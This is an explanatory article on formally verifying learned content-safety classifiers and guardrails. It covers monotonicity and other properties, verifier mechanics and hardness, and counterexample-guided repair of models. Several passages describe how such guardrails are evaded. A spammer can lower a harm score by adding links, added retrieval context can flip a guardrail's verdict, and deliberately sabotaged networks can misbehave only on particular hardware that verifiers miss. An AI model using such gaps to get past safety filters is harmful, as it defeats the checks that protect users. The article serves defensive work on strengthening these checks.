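# Formal verification of learned content-safety classifiers over all possible inputs

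## What does it mean to prove something about a safety classifier on every input?

A safety classifier is a learned model that scores content for harm and blocks whatever scores above a threshold. Social networks use such models against spam and malicious links, and companies that run chatbots use them to stop requests for dangerous instructions. Researchers who study language models usually call them guardrails. Developers normally judge a classifier by running it on examples with known answers. Formal verification, a method that computer scientists developed for hardware and conventional software, uses a program called a verifier. The verifier takes a precise statement about the classifier and tries to prove it for every input the statement covers, including inputs unlike anything in the training data. If the statement is false, the verifier can return an input that violates it, and developers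 can then adjust the model and run the verifier again. The guarantees this process could provide depend on which statements a verifier can handle and how closely those statements match the claim that the classifier recognises harm.

### Scores and thresholds

In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers to detect spam accounts on Twitter. The input is a feature vector, a fixed-length list of numbers that describes an item, rather than the text of the tweets. Each account's vector has 15 numbers, including its age in days, its follower count and how heavily its tweets rely on links. The classifier computes a single score from these numbers and labels the account as spam if the score is 0 or more. Newer safety models also use account data. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes one that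 estimates whether a ChatGPT user is under 18 from signals such as how long the account has existed and what hours its owner is active.

The feature map turns a raw item into its feature vector. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines it as a function and notes that it usually has no inverse. Two different accounts can have the same vector, and some vectors correspond to no account.

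A chatbot prompt is text, so it must first be converted into numbers. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) built and studied three text guardrails based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. In each, a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) converts the text into a vector. A last layer then computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and converts it into a score between 0 and 1. The transformer is therefore also a feature map, but training rather than an engineer determined what the numbers measure.

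Either kind of classifier can let harmful content through (a missed harm, or false negative) or block harmless content (a false alarm, or false positive). *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives an example of a prompt that could trigger a false alarm: "How can I not bomb the test at school?" Chen and colleagues' baseline classifier for spam accounts, a sum of small decision trees trained with XGBoost, caught 87.0% of the spam accounts in the test set and wrongly flagged 2.3% of the genuine ones.

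Setting a classifier's threshold to catch more harmful inputs can also make it flag more harmless ones. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) tested guardrails that screen instructions to robots. The researchers first set each guardrail's threshold so that it flagged one of 71 harmless instructions. When they changed the thresholds to flag seven of the 71, the guardrails still missed between 13% and 62% of the instructions with implied harm, depending on the model, and flagged up to 13 of 51 other harmless instructions. Developers of commercial systems often start by deciding how many false alarms they can accept. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, set thresholds for several of Anthropic's classifiers so that they would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in a public collection, and the final system flagged 0.05% of production traffic.

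### What a test set can support

The XGBoost baseline correctly classified 92.2% of the 4,000 accounts in its test set. We can use that figure to estimate the error rate on similar accounts, but not to prove anything about all accounts. Even if the model had classified all 4,000 correctly, its error rate on similar accounts could still be as high as about 0.075%, at 95% confidence, and a spammer needs to find only one error. The space of inputs is also far larger than any sample. If each of the 15 features could take just ten values, there would be 10¹⁵ different vectors.

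New inputs may also differ from the old ones. Chen and colleagues note that data in security applications shift constantly, partly because attackers choose inputs unlike those the defenders have seen. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025), the text guardrail Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91% of prompts from public benchmarks, but only 34% of 145 new prompts written by the researchers. They suspect that the model had overfitted to the benchmarks or had seen some of those prompts in training. A guardrail's verdict can also change when the user's query stays the same. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that surrounding a query with context like that of a document-retrieval system changed the verdict in 10.9% of cases on average.

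Red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately attack a classifier, tests more relevant inputs than a random sample does, but it has the same limit. As Kezins and colleagues observe, it establishes that the attempted attacks failed, but not whether others would succeed.

### Properties of one input and of two

A claim about all inputs needs a form that a program can check. Francobaldi, Lombardi and Lodi (2025), in *SMiLE*, use a general one, which for a single input reads:

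for all x in X: if Q(x) holds, then R(f(x)) holds

A property of a classifier f is a claim that, for every input in a domain X, if the input meets a condition Q, then the output of f meets a condition R. The domain is the set of inputs that the claim is about. A social network might require that every account less than a day old, with no followers and a link in every tweet, scores at least 0. In this case, Q is true of exactly those accounts and R is "the score is at least 0". An input that meets Q but whose score fails R is a counterexample, and a single counterexample refutes the property.

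Many useful requirements compare two inputs. Monotonicity is the main example: raising a chosen feature, with the others fixed, never lowers the harm score. For a feature with index j, Chen and colleagues write it as a statement about pairs:

for all x and x′ in X: if xⱼ ≤ x′ⱼ, and xᵢ = x′ᵢ for every other feature i, then f(x) ≤ f(x′)

Suppose a spam account scores 0.4, and the score drops to −0.1 when its owner raises the share of tweets with links and changes nothing else. The two versions of the account together form a counterexample to monotonicity in links. Neither score looks wrong by itself, but the spammer has evaded the filter by behaving worse. By contrast, an increase in account age or follower count should never raise the score, because new accounts are more suspicious and followers cost spammers money.

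Chen and colleagues defined five properties, all of which concern pairs of inputs. Stability, for example, limits how much the score can change when one feature changes to any other value. The XGBoost baseline was 92.2% accurate but violated all five properties.

### Local and global properties

The rule about day-old accounts and the monotonicity rule are both global properties, since they cover every input in the stated domain. A local property covers only the inputs close to one given example. The standard one is local robustness, which requires every input within a small distance ε of an example x₀ to receive the same class as x₀. Researchers usually attempt this proof for each example in a test set and report the percentage that succeed. Each successful proof is valid, but the percentage, like any test-set figure, doesn't measure what happens around examples outside the set. *Verifying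 Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) describes the result as sparse coverage of the input space.

Chen and colleagues also trained a neural network to be monotonic in the neighbourhood of its training accounts, using a method that generates attacks during training. A later attack still produced a pair of inputs that violated monotonicity over the full input space.

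Making a local property global can change its meaning. In an example from Boetius and Leue, any two inputs within distance ε of each other must receive the same class, everywhere in the domain. If the features vary continuously, any two inputs are connected by a series of steps shorter than ε, and the class may not change at any step, so the classifier must give every input the same class. To avoid this, Boetius and Leue discuss limiting how much the score may change over a short distance, or adding an extra output that marks inputs near the decision boundary. Monotonicity doesn't have this problem, because a score can rise with the number of links and still separate spam from the rest.

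### Verifiers, falsifiers and the words SAT and UNSAT

A verifier can prove that a property holds. A falsifier searches for violations and is often much faster, but it cannot prove that there are none. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, count adversarial attacks as falsifiers, including attacks that follow the gradient of a network's output towards a wrong answer. When a gradient-based attack found no violation in a neural network, Chen and colleagues recorded the result as a question mark, because a stronger attack might have found one.

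Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true. Neither quality is enough alone, since a program that always answers "true" is complete and one that never does is sound. A verifier with both always decides the question eventually, but the time needed can be a serious obstacle. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, shows that deciding monotonicity is co-NP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero and are among the most common building blocks. For every known method, the worst-case running time can grow exponentially with the size of such a network. Many verifiers therefore give up completeness and sometimes answer "unknown", but they remain useful because they are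 still sound, so any property they declare true is proved.

Verifiers commonly work by looking for a violation. Instead of proving directly that Q(x) always leads to R(f(x)), as *MUC-G4* (2025) sets out, they ask whether some x satisfies both Q(x) and the negation of R(f(x)). The answers take their names from logic:

| Answer | Meaning for the search | Meaning for the property |
|---|---|---|
| SAT (satisfiable) | some input meets the conditions for a violation | false, with a counterexample |
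| UNSAT (unsatisfiable) | no input meets them | proved |

For a guardrail, Kezins and colleagues use "SAT" to report that the classifier fails to block at least one point in a region it should block entirely. A newcomer may misread this result as good news.

A SAT answer is also easier for an outsider to check than an UNSAT answer. For SAT, it is enough to run the counterexample through the network and look at the output. For UNSAT, the verifier has to produce a proof certificate that another program can check, as *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) explains. Verifiers do make errors, and the annual contest described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) awards 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong answer. *The 6th International Verification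 of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) reports that the previous year's contest included a set of problems in which every property was false and the counterexamples were hard to find, so an answer of UNSAT probably pointed to a bug in the verifier.

Even a correct proof is about a mathematical function, which the program running on a server only approximates. Computers round numbers, so the order of operations can change the result. In one common number format, with rounding downwards, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász and colleagues built networks that use such differences to misbehave only on particular hardware or software, and every verifier they tested missed it. These networks were deliberately sabotaged, and an honestly trained classifier is unlikely to diverge so far from its mathematical function, but a proof about "every input" still covers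 only that function.

### A proved property is not a correct classifier

"The classifier is right on every input" is harder to put into the general form than "the classifier is monotone in links on every input", because it requires a condition that is true exactly when the content is harmful, and nobody has such a formal definition for text. Hand-labeled examples do not provide one either. *GLiGuard* (2026) attributes a substantial share of its guardrail's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably wrong labels. With feature vectors, being right on every input can also be impossible, because if a spam account and a genuine account have the same 15 numbers, any classifier that reads only those numbers must be wrong about one of them.

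Monotonicity avoids the problem because it doesn't require a definition of harm. It constrains how scores relate to each other, but not which accounts should get a high one. A classifier that gives every account a score of 1, and so blocks everything, is monotone in every feature because f(x) ≤ f(x′) becomes 1 ≤ 1 for any pair of accounts. A verifier would correctly return UNSAT. It would do the same for a classifier that gives every account a score of 0 and blocks nothing. Adding properties can exclude these cases, for instance by requiring a high score for one group of accounts and a low score for another, but these requirements don't constrain accounts outside both groups.

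In a less extreme case, Chen and colleagues trained a linear classifier, which adds up the features with fixed weights, and allowed no weight to have the wrong sign, so the classifier is monotone on every input. It caught 70.1% of the spam accounts in the test set, while the XGBoost baseline, which violated all five properties, caught 87.0% at nearly the same rate of false alarms. Chen and colleagues therefore define the training problem as minimizing the error on the training data, subject to the condition that the chosen properties hold for all inputs.

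## How can a verifier check every possible feature vector?

A verifier relies on the structure of the model, because continuous features allow infinitely many feature vectors and no program can test them one at a time. A network of ReLU units divides the feature space into finitely many regions and computes a score that is linear within each one. The highest and lowest scores in a region therefore lie at its corners, but there are often far too many regions to list.

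A network small enough to check by hand shows how this works. Suppose a spam filter reads one feature, the number of links x in a message, between 0 and 5. Its score is

s(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 2)

and it blocks any message that scores 3.5 or more. Up to two links, ReLU(x − 2) is zero and the score is 2x, which rises from 0 to 4. Beyond two links the score is 2x − 3(x − 2) = 6 − x, which falls. A message with two links scores 4, so the filter blocks it. If the spammer adds three more links, the score drops to 1 and the message gets through. One more link would have been enough, since s(3) = 3. The property that should rule this out is monotonicity in x.

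### Two copies of the network

Monotonicity compares two messages, so the verifier works with two copies of the network that have the same weights. One copy reads x and the other reads x′. The verifier looks for numbers that satisfy

0 ≤ x ≤ x′ ≤ 5 and s(x) > s(x′)

Checking whether raising one feature can lower the score of a 15-feature classifier takes only 16 input variables, because the two copies of the classifier share the 14 features that stay fixed. Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020) point out in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* that one such query per feature is enough to check several features. If no single feature has a counterexample, raising several together cannot lower the score either.

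Only the ReLU units prevent us from solving the query with ordinary algebra. Once we know whether a unit's input is positive or negative, we can replace the unit with a linear equation. The two copies contain four units, which makes 16 combinations. But the number of links is never negative, so ReLU(x) is always x, and the same holds for x′. Only ReLU(x − 2), which we call the excess unit, can switch on or off in each copy, so four cases remain. In each case, the constraints and the drop in score, s(x) − s(x′), are linear, so a linear program (a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints) finds the largest drop.

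| Case | Drop in score | Largest drop | Where it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| x ≤ 2 and x′ ≤ 2 | 2x − 2x′ | 0 | x = x′ |
| x ≤ 2 and x′ ≥ 2 | 2x + x′ − 6 | 3 | x = 2, x′ = 5 |
| x ≥ 2 and x′ ≥ 2 | x′ − x | 3 | x = 2, x′ = 5 |
| x ≥ 2 and x′ ≤ 2 | 0 | 0 | x = x′ = 2 |

The largest violation is the pair (2, 5), where the score falls by 3. With a weight of −2 instead of −3, every entry in the third column would be 0, which would prove monotonicity for every pair of numbers between 0 and 5, including fractions. A filter that counts links needs the proof only for whole numbers. If the solver allows fractions, it may return a counterexample with 2.4 links, which refutes the property over the real numbers but corresponds to no message. Developers can avoid this by telling the solver that x is a whole number.

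### How solvers organize the cases

A network with 300 units that can each switch on or off has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 10⁹⁰. Practical solvers can rule out most of them without checking each one.

One approach uses an SMT solver, a program that combines a search over true-or-false choices with a procedure for arithmetic. Sivaraman and colleagues encode each ReLU as two rules: the output equals the input y if y is positive, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the solver tries x > 2 together with x′ ≤ 2. The arithmetic procedure finds that this contradicts x ≤ x′, and the solver records that the two choices can never occur together. In a large network, this eliminates every combination that contains both choices.

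Sivaraman and colleagues used a variant that returns the largest violation instead of the first. Finding the worst pair for a single feature took 48.29 minutes on a network that predicts the fuel consumption of cars. When they fixed one input of the pair and searched only for the other, the solver took a few seconds. This faster search is useful for checking one prediction, but it doesn't verify the rest of the domain.

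Mixed-integer programming replaces the two rules with a switch variable d, which must be 0 or 1. For the excess unit, with input z = x − 2 and output b, the constraints are

b ≥ 0, b ≥ z, b ≤ 3d, b ≤ z + 2(1 − d)

Setting d to 0 forces b to be 0, and setting d to 1 forces b to equal z. The numbers 3 and 2 appear because z ranges from −2 to 3. The solver first lets d take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the query into one linear program, and then fixes the switches at 0 or 1, one at a time. Chen and colleagues applied integer programming to classifiers built from decision rules, which have no ReLU units but do have conditions that are either met or not.

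### Fast bounds and why they fail

A method that needs less computation is to calculate a range for each unit and pass the ranges forward through the network. In the links example, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 5, so twice that lies between 0 and 10. The excess unit lies between 0 and 3, so its contribution lies between −9 and 0. Adding the two ranges gives [−9, 10], which is wider than the score's true range of [0, 4].

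These interval bounds are sound, meaning that no score falls outside them, but they are loose. Suppose a developer wants to prove that the score never exceeds 5. The property is true, but an upper bound of 10 cannot prove it, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is 10 because interval arithmetic bounds each term separately, using five links for the first term and at most two for the second, even though both terms depend on the same x.

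The problem is worse for monotonicity. Even if we knew the exact range of each copy, [0, 4], the difference between the two scores could still be anything from −4 to 4. No method that bounds the copies separately can prove monotonicity, unless the score is constant. The verifier has to carry the relation x ≤ x′ through the layers. Until recently, the standard file format for queries made this difficult. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) explain in *VNN-LIB 2.0* that the old version allowed only one network applied once, so users merged two copies into a single larger model before verification. Solvers could then no longer share bounds between the copies, and the file they verified differed from the one developers deployed. The new version lets a query apply the same network several times.

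Splitting the domain makes the bounds tighter. Between 0 and 2 links, interval arithmetic gives exactly [0, 4]. If we cut the rest of the domain into six pieces, each half a link wide, no piece has an upper bound above 5. These seven calculations together prove the property, which a single calculation over the whole domain could not. But the number of boxes multiplies with each feature. Seven pieces for each of 15 features would make 7¹⁵ boxes, nearly five trillion.

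Another remedy is to bound each unit with sloping lines instead of constants. Li, Song and Li (2026), in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification*, describe the usual choice. For the excess unit it gives

α(x − 2) ≤ ReLU(x − 2) ≤ 0.6x

where α can be any number from 0 to 1. The upper line connects the unit's true values at the two ends of the domain. Substituting the lower line into the score gives s(x) ≤ 2x − 3α(x − 2). With α = 2/3 the terms in x cancel and the bound is 4. The upper line gives s(x) ≥ 0.2x, which is never below 0. The result is [0, 4], the exact range, without any splitting. In deeper networks the errors accumulate from layer to layer and the bounds are rarely exact, but they are still much tighter than intervals. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the annual competition in both 2025 and 2026, adjusts the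 slopes automatically by gradient ascent.

### Branch and bound

The leading verifiers combine such bounds with case splitting in a method called branch and bound, which we can illustrate with the monotonicity query.

The verifier first replaces the excess unit in both copies with its linear bounds and calculates the largest possible drop in score, which is 3.6 at x = x′ = 2. This cannot be a real violation, because both inputs are the same message. Li and colleagues call such a point a spurious counterexample. It arises because the upper bound, 0.6x′, allows the excess unit to output 1.2 at two links, when its true output is 0. This makes the second message's score appear to be 0.4 instead of 4.

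The verifier now splits on that unit. If x′ ≤ 2, the largest possible drop is 0, so this branch contains no violation and the verifier discards it. If x′ ≥ 2, the largest drop is 3, at the pair (2, 5). The verifier runs the real network on both inputs, confirms the violation, and ends the search. The search took two branches instead of four cases because the excess unit in the other copy never needed a split. For a true property, the search continues until the verifier has discarded every branch, and the discarded branches together form the proof.

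The order of the splits can matter a great deal. Li and colleagues give an example with two units that have equal weight in the output. One unit's input ranges from −2 to 18 and the other's from −4 to 4. Splitting the narrower unit removes more of the error, because at the spurious counterexample the linear bound is off by 2.0 for that unit and by 1.0 for the wider one. Choosing by width would favor the wider unit. Their method chooses by the bound's error at the counterexample, and in their experiments on image classifiers it reduced both the number of branches and the running time.

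### What worst-case hardness implies

Better splitting cannot remove the difficulty for every network. Wurm's proof that monotonicity of ReLU networks is co-NP-complete shows where the difficulty comes from. It starts with a logical formula made of clauses with three conditions each. Deciding whether such a formula has a solution is a classic hard problem. Wurm converts the formula into a small ReLU network g, whose output is 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution but reaches 1 somewhere if it has one. The construction then adds a feature t between 0 and 1 and defines the score as

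ReLU(g(z) − t)

If the formula has no solution, the score is always 0, so it is monotone in t. If the formula has a solution z, raising t from 0 to 1 lowers the score at z from 1 to 0. Any program that decides monotonicity for every ReLU network would therefore also solve every such formula. Research on rules extracted from networks had already established this classification for ReLU networks, as Wurm acknowledges, but the new proof builds the network explicitly and extends to other kinds of units. With the S-shaped units used in older networks, the problem is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations has no real solution.

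The result means that, unless P = NP, no sound and complete verifier is fast on every ReLU network. This difficulty is not limited to networks with finely tuned weights. In *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, Soltanalian (2026) proves, under a standard assumption similar to P ≠ NP, that no sound and complete verifier has polynomial expected running time for every starting network, even after a little random noise is added to the weights.

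We can't tell from this whether a particular spam classifier is hard to verify. The 2026 competition included 100 networks built from random formulas of the same three-condition type, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved every one. Difficulty also depends on more than the function a network computes. Another set of problems came from a program that rewrites a network to compute the same function with more units that can switch, which makes the same property harder to verify.

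The number of units that can switch within the domain, together with the looseness of the bounds, is a better guide to difficulty. If the links example covered only messages with up to two links, the excess unit would always be off and the verifier would have no cases to split. A local property is usually easier to verify than a global one because most units stay on or stay off close to one example, while many more can switch over the whole domain.

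These complexity results concern feedforward networks with a fixed number of inputs and do not carry over directly to transformers that read text of any length.

### What solvers handled in 2025 and 2026

The competitions give the best public evidence of what is feasible. The main track grew from 16 sets of problems in 2025 to 24 in 2026. In 2026 it contained 3,373 queries, and α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of them, or 94%, on a rented cloud machine with one GPU. Ladner and colleagues report the size of the networks and the results for each set. Four of the sets show how much the problems vary:

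| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | What each query covers | Most queries solved by one tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | every state of the system | 12 of 12 (6 proved) |
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | 5 | part of the state space | 186 of 186 (139 proved) |
| Networks for databases and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | ranges of inputs | 194 of 194 (all proved) |
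| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | small changes to one image | 18 of 18 (all proved) |

A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of what a verifier can prove about it. VGG16 is about 10,000 times the size of an ACAS Xu network, but each of its queries covers only inputs close to a single image. A set of much smaller image classifiers was harder to verify, even though its queries were also local. The best tool solved 38 of the 60 queries, which were chosen to cover a wide range of difficulty and included some that α,β-CROWN had failed to solve in 1,000 seconds.

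Verification of small networks has become much faster. When researchers first verified ACAS Xu, some queries took days and others never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 queries within a limit of 116 seconds per query. Some of the improvement comes from eliminating cases earlier. According to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, α,β-CROWN gained a method that year for discarding parts of a branch that cannot contain a violation. The method cut total running time by more than half on one family of control problems.

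The evidence for monotonicity is more limited. The 2026 competition introduced 50 monotonicity queries about ACAS Xu networks, written in the new format. Four tools refuted all 50, so none was proved. Verifiers can therefore find violating pairs in networks of this size within minutes, but these results do not show how long a proof would take, since a refutation needs only one pair. The database and streaming set is more encouraging, because it includes monotonicity properties and α,β-CROWN proved every query in it.

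A classifier like the 15-feature one for Twitter accounts could use a network no larger than those in ACAS Xu. Given these results, exact verification over its whole domain looks plausible, but the competition has no close equivalent. The control networks that tools checked over every state had at most six inputs.

Ladner and colleagues also counted 94 answers from NeuralSAT that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from α,β-CROWN. Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, had none and came second overall.

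### When rounding breaks a proof

Rounding can break a proof even for a tiny model that nobody has sabotaged. Take a score that rises until a message has two links and then stays level:

r(x) = 0.1·ReLU(x) − 0.1·ReLU(x − 2)

Suppose the filter blocks messages that score 0.2 or more. In exact arithmetic the score is monotone, and the filter blocks every message with at least two links. In double precision, the standard 64-bit number format, the first product in the score for five links is 0.5, the second is 0.30000000000000004, and their difference is 0.19999999999999996. The filter therefore lets this message through but blocks a message with two links, whose computed score is 0.2. The running program violates monotonicity even though the proof of monotonicity is correct.

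*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a search method that found the same problem in a real verifier, MIPVerify, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, when the networks ran in PyTorch. Szász and colleagues explain that verifying with more digits does not help, because the proof would still be about the exact function. They also show that interval arithmetic may fail to contain the deployed result even if it always rounds bounds outwards. The bounds are certain to contain that result only if the verifier uses an order of additions that produces the extreme values. On parallel hardware, the order can change from one run to the next.

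The competition had to deal with rounding too. Its earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the constraints by a small tolerance, so the judges could count two tools as correct when one proved a property and the other refuted it. Since 2026, the input of a counterexample has to meet the constraints exactly. If the network's output misses them by no more than 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample still earns its points, but the judges do not penalize a tool that claimed a proof on the basis of that counterexample.

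A verifier could in principle reason about the rounded arithmetic directly, and the new query format lets users specify the number type. But the exact problem then appears to become harder. Wurm cites a result by Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer that verifying networks in arithmetic with a fixed number of digits is PSPACE-complete for one general type of property. Most computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than those in co-NP.

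Developers can often settle for showing that the deployed score never differs from the exact score by more than δ. A proof that the exact score is monotonic then guarantees that raising the feature lowers the deployed score by at most 2δ. If the feature is a whole number of links, they can also require each additional link to raise the exact score by more than 2δ, which ensures that adding links never lowers the deployed score. Establishing δ is difficult when the order of operations is unknown. Szász and colleagues suggest fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because it allows a guaranteed limit on the rounding error.

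## How does training alternate between counterexamples and repair?

Counterexample-guided training combines a verifier with a method for changing the model. In its simplest form it has five steps:

1. Train the classifier on labeled examples.
2. Ask the verifier whether any input, or pair of inputs, violates the property. If the answer is UNSAT, stop.
3. If the answer is SAT, store the counterexample.
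4. Change the parameters so that the classifier satisfies the property on every stored counterexample, while keeping its error on the labeled examples low.
5. Return to step 2.

Without the stored set, one repair could undo another, or more training on the labeled examples could bring back an old violation. Developers have a proof only if the loop stops at step 2, which may never happen. If they stop the loop earlier, or the verifier returns "unknown", the model may violate the property less often than before, but developers have no guarantee that it always satisfies the property.

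### From writing programs to training networks

The loop comes from program synthesis, in which a computer writes part of a program. *Combinatorial Sketching for Finite Programs* (Solar-Lezama, Tancau and colleagues, 2006) describes a system in which programmers leave gaps in a fast program and supply a slower, simpler version as the specification. In one example, the program must mark the rightmost 0 in a binary word, so that 1010 0111 becomes 0000 1000. The programmer guesses that the answer has the form ~(x + ?) & (x + ?), where ~ flips every bit and & keeps the 1s that two words share. One solver searches for constants that give the right result on a few stored inputs, starting with a single random one. A second solver searches for an input on which the completed program and the specification differ. If it finds one, that input joins the stored set and the first solver tries again. In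 this example, the constants are 0 and 1.

A few inputs are often enough to fill the gaps correctly. One checksum routine had 512 unknown bits and more than four billion possible inputs, and the loop completed it in 25 rounds. *Sketching Concurrent Data Structures* (Solar-Lezama, Jones and Bodík, 2008) calls the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS, and many papers on neural networks use the same name.

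In a neural network, the weights take the place of the gaps, and the property that of the specification. The solver in program synthesis either finds constants that are right on every stored input or shows that none exist. Repair is less reliable for networks because gradient descent, the usual training method, lowers an average error and may leave some stored counterexamples unrepaired.

### Repairing the links example

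The spam filter from the previous section needs only one round. If we write w for its second weight, its score is

s(x) = 2·ReLU(x) + w·ReLU(x − 2)

and training has set w to −3. The verifier returned the pair (2, 5), on which the score falls from 4 to 1. The score for two links is 4 whatever w is, and the score for five links is 10 + 3w. Monotonicity on this pair therefore requires

10 + 3w ≥ 4, so w ≥ −2

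The smallest sufficient change raises w from −3 to −2. The score now rises to 4 at two links and stays there. The filter is monotone with this weight, as the previous section showed, so the verifier returns UNSAT on the next run.

A weaker counterexample would have required another round of repair. The pair (1, 5) also violates monotonicity, but fixing it requires only 10 + 3w ≥ 2, which w = −8/3 satisfies. Five links would then score 2, still below the 4 for two links, so the verifier would have to return a second counterexample. Some methods therefore search for the largest violation in each round, although that search takes more time.

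The repair also changes the filter's verdicts. With a threshold of 3.5, the old filter blocked messages with exactly two links, and the new one blocks messages with two or more. If many genuine newsletters in the training data had four links, that could be why training produced −3, and the repaired filter would block them all. More training cannot solve this while the number of links is the only feature, because no monotone score can block two links and allow four.

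### Adding counterexamples to the training data

The simplest repair for a larger network is to label each counterexample correctly, add it to the training data and retrain. Wei, Jia and colleagues do this in *Building Verified Neural Networks for Computer Systems with Ouroboros* (2023) for small networks that replace parts of databases and operating systems. They trace the first use of such a loop on neural networks to NeVer, a tool that Pulina and Tacchella published in 2011.

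Ouroboros speeds up the basic loop in two ways. Its verifier returns several counterexamples from different parts of the input space, and the program samples more training points around them. Before each new verification, the program also tests the network on old counterexamples and resumes training if the network fails. These changes made the loop 2.8 times as fast on average.

To check monotonicity, Ouroboros bounds the slope of the score instead of comparing two copies of the network. If the slope in a feature is never negative in a region, the score cannot fall there as that feature increases. In the repaired links filter, the slope of the excess unit is always between 0 and 1, so with w = −2 the slope of the score is between 0 and 2, which proves monotonicity without splitting the region. With w = −3 the lower bound is −1, so Ouroboros would split the region and try again, giving up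 when the pieces become too small.

Wei and colleagues tested five applications. The first was a database index, for which verified training took 47 seconds instead of 34. The table gives the results for the other four:

| What the network predicts | Required property | Ordinary training | Verified training | Test accuracy, ordinary | Test accuracy, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime of an object in memory | at most one category off | 5 s | 25 s | 86.0% | 87.6% |
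| Number of rows a database query returns | monotone in the range of the query | 19 s | 43 s | 88.9% | 88.0% |
| Delay of a storage request | monotone in queue length | 3 s | 47 s | 96.1% | 97.7% |
| Whether a location had a crime | at most 2.5% false positives | 1 s | 474 s | 99.9% | 99.5% |

The first three networks in the table have a proof for every input in the domain. The last has a proof about a proportion of inputs, so individual errors remain possible. Accuracy on ordinary test data barely changed, and it improved for storage delays, probably because longer queues do cause longer delays. Each network had at most 13 input variables.

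This kind of repair needs a label for each counterexample, and a property doesn't always determine one. Suppose the output must stay below 10 and the network returns 20. The property rules out 20, but any number below 10 would satisfy it. In such cases Ouroboros penalizes only the amount by which the output exceeds 10.

Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin (2024), in *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks*, choose the label that satisfies the property and is closest to the network's own output. This can weaken a safety classifier. For the pair (2, 5) in the links example, the closest acceptable labels would be 2.5 for both messages, which moves each score by 1.5. Both labels are below the threshold of 3.5, so training on them would teach the filter to let through a two-link message that it used to block. Developers would have to add a rule that a repair may not lower the score of known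 spam.

Zavatteri and colleagues tested their method on networks with 28 inputs that rate how appropriate a household robot's actions are. One property required that mopping close to a person never get a higher rating than mopping close to an animal. The loop reached a proof for all 15 combinations of network shape and learning rate, in times ranging from about a minute over two rounds to more than 14 hours over 136 rounds. In the slowest case, error on the test set rose from 0.060 to 0.161, and most of the time went into training rather than verification because every round started again from random weights.

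### Projecting the weights

In the links example, we calculated the new weight directly from the counterexample. This repair is a special case of projection, which finds the smallest change to the weights that satisfies every stored counterexample. If the first weight, a, can also change, the pair (2, 5) requires 5a + 3w ≥ 2a, or a + w ≥ 0. The nearest solution to a = 2 and w = −3, measured by the sum of squared changes, is a = 2.5 and w = −2.5. The score then levels off at 5 instead of 4.

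Projection is easy here because the score is linear in the weights we changed. In a deep network, the score is linear in the last layer's weights but not in all the weights together, so *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2025) projects only the last layer. It does this after every step of ordinary training. Once training ends, it alternates between searching for counterexamples and projecting until no counterexample remains. If it reaches a limit on the number of rounds first, the model is improved but not guaranteed to be free of counterexamples.

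For every SMLE network reported, training ended with a proof that the network satisfied its property. Each property applied to one input at a time, for example by banning two labels that rarely occur together on the same item. Correcting each forbidden output after the network produces it also guarantees the property, but for the labeling tasks this was up to about 8,000 times slower than running an ordinary network. The SMLE networks took about twice as long as an ordinary network.

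### Training on the verifier's bounds

Training on a counterexample corrects the model at one point, or one pair of points, and nearby violations may survive. *ART* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) trains on whole regions of the input space instead. For each region, it uses sound bounds to calculate how badly the property could fail, and adds that amount to the training loss. Gradient descent then reduces this worst case. If the total across all regions reaches zero, the bounds computed during training prove that no input can violate the property.

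Loose bounds can make this method change the weights too much. In the links example, the filter is already monotone when w is −2, but linear bounds over the whole domain still allow a drop of 2.4. The bound reaches zero only when w is 0, and a message with five links would then score 10. During training, ART reduces this problem by splitting the regions with the largest possible violations. A split at two links would make the bounds exact, so w = −2 would be enough.

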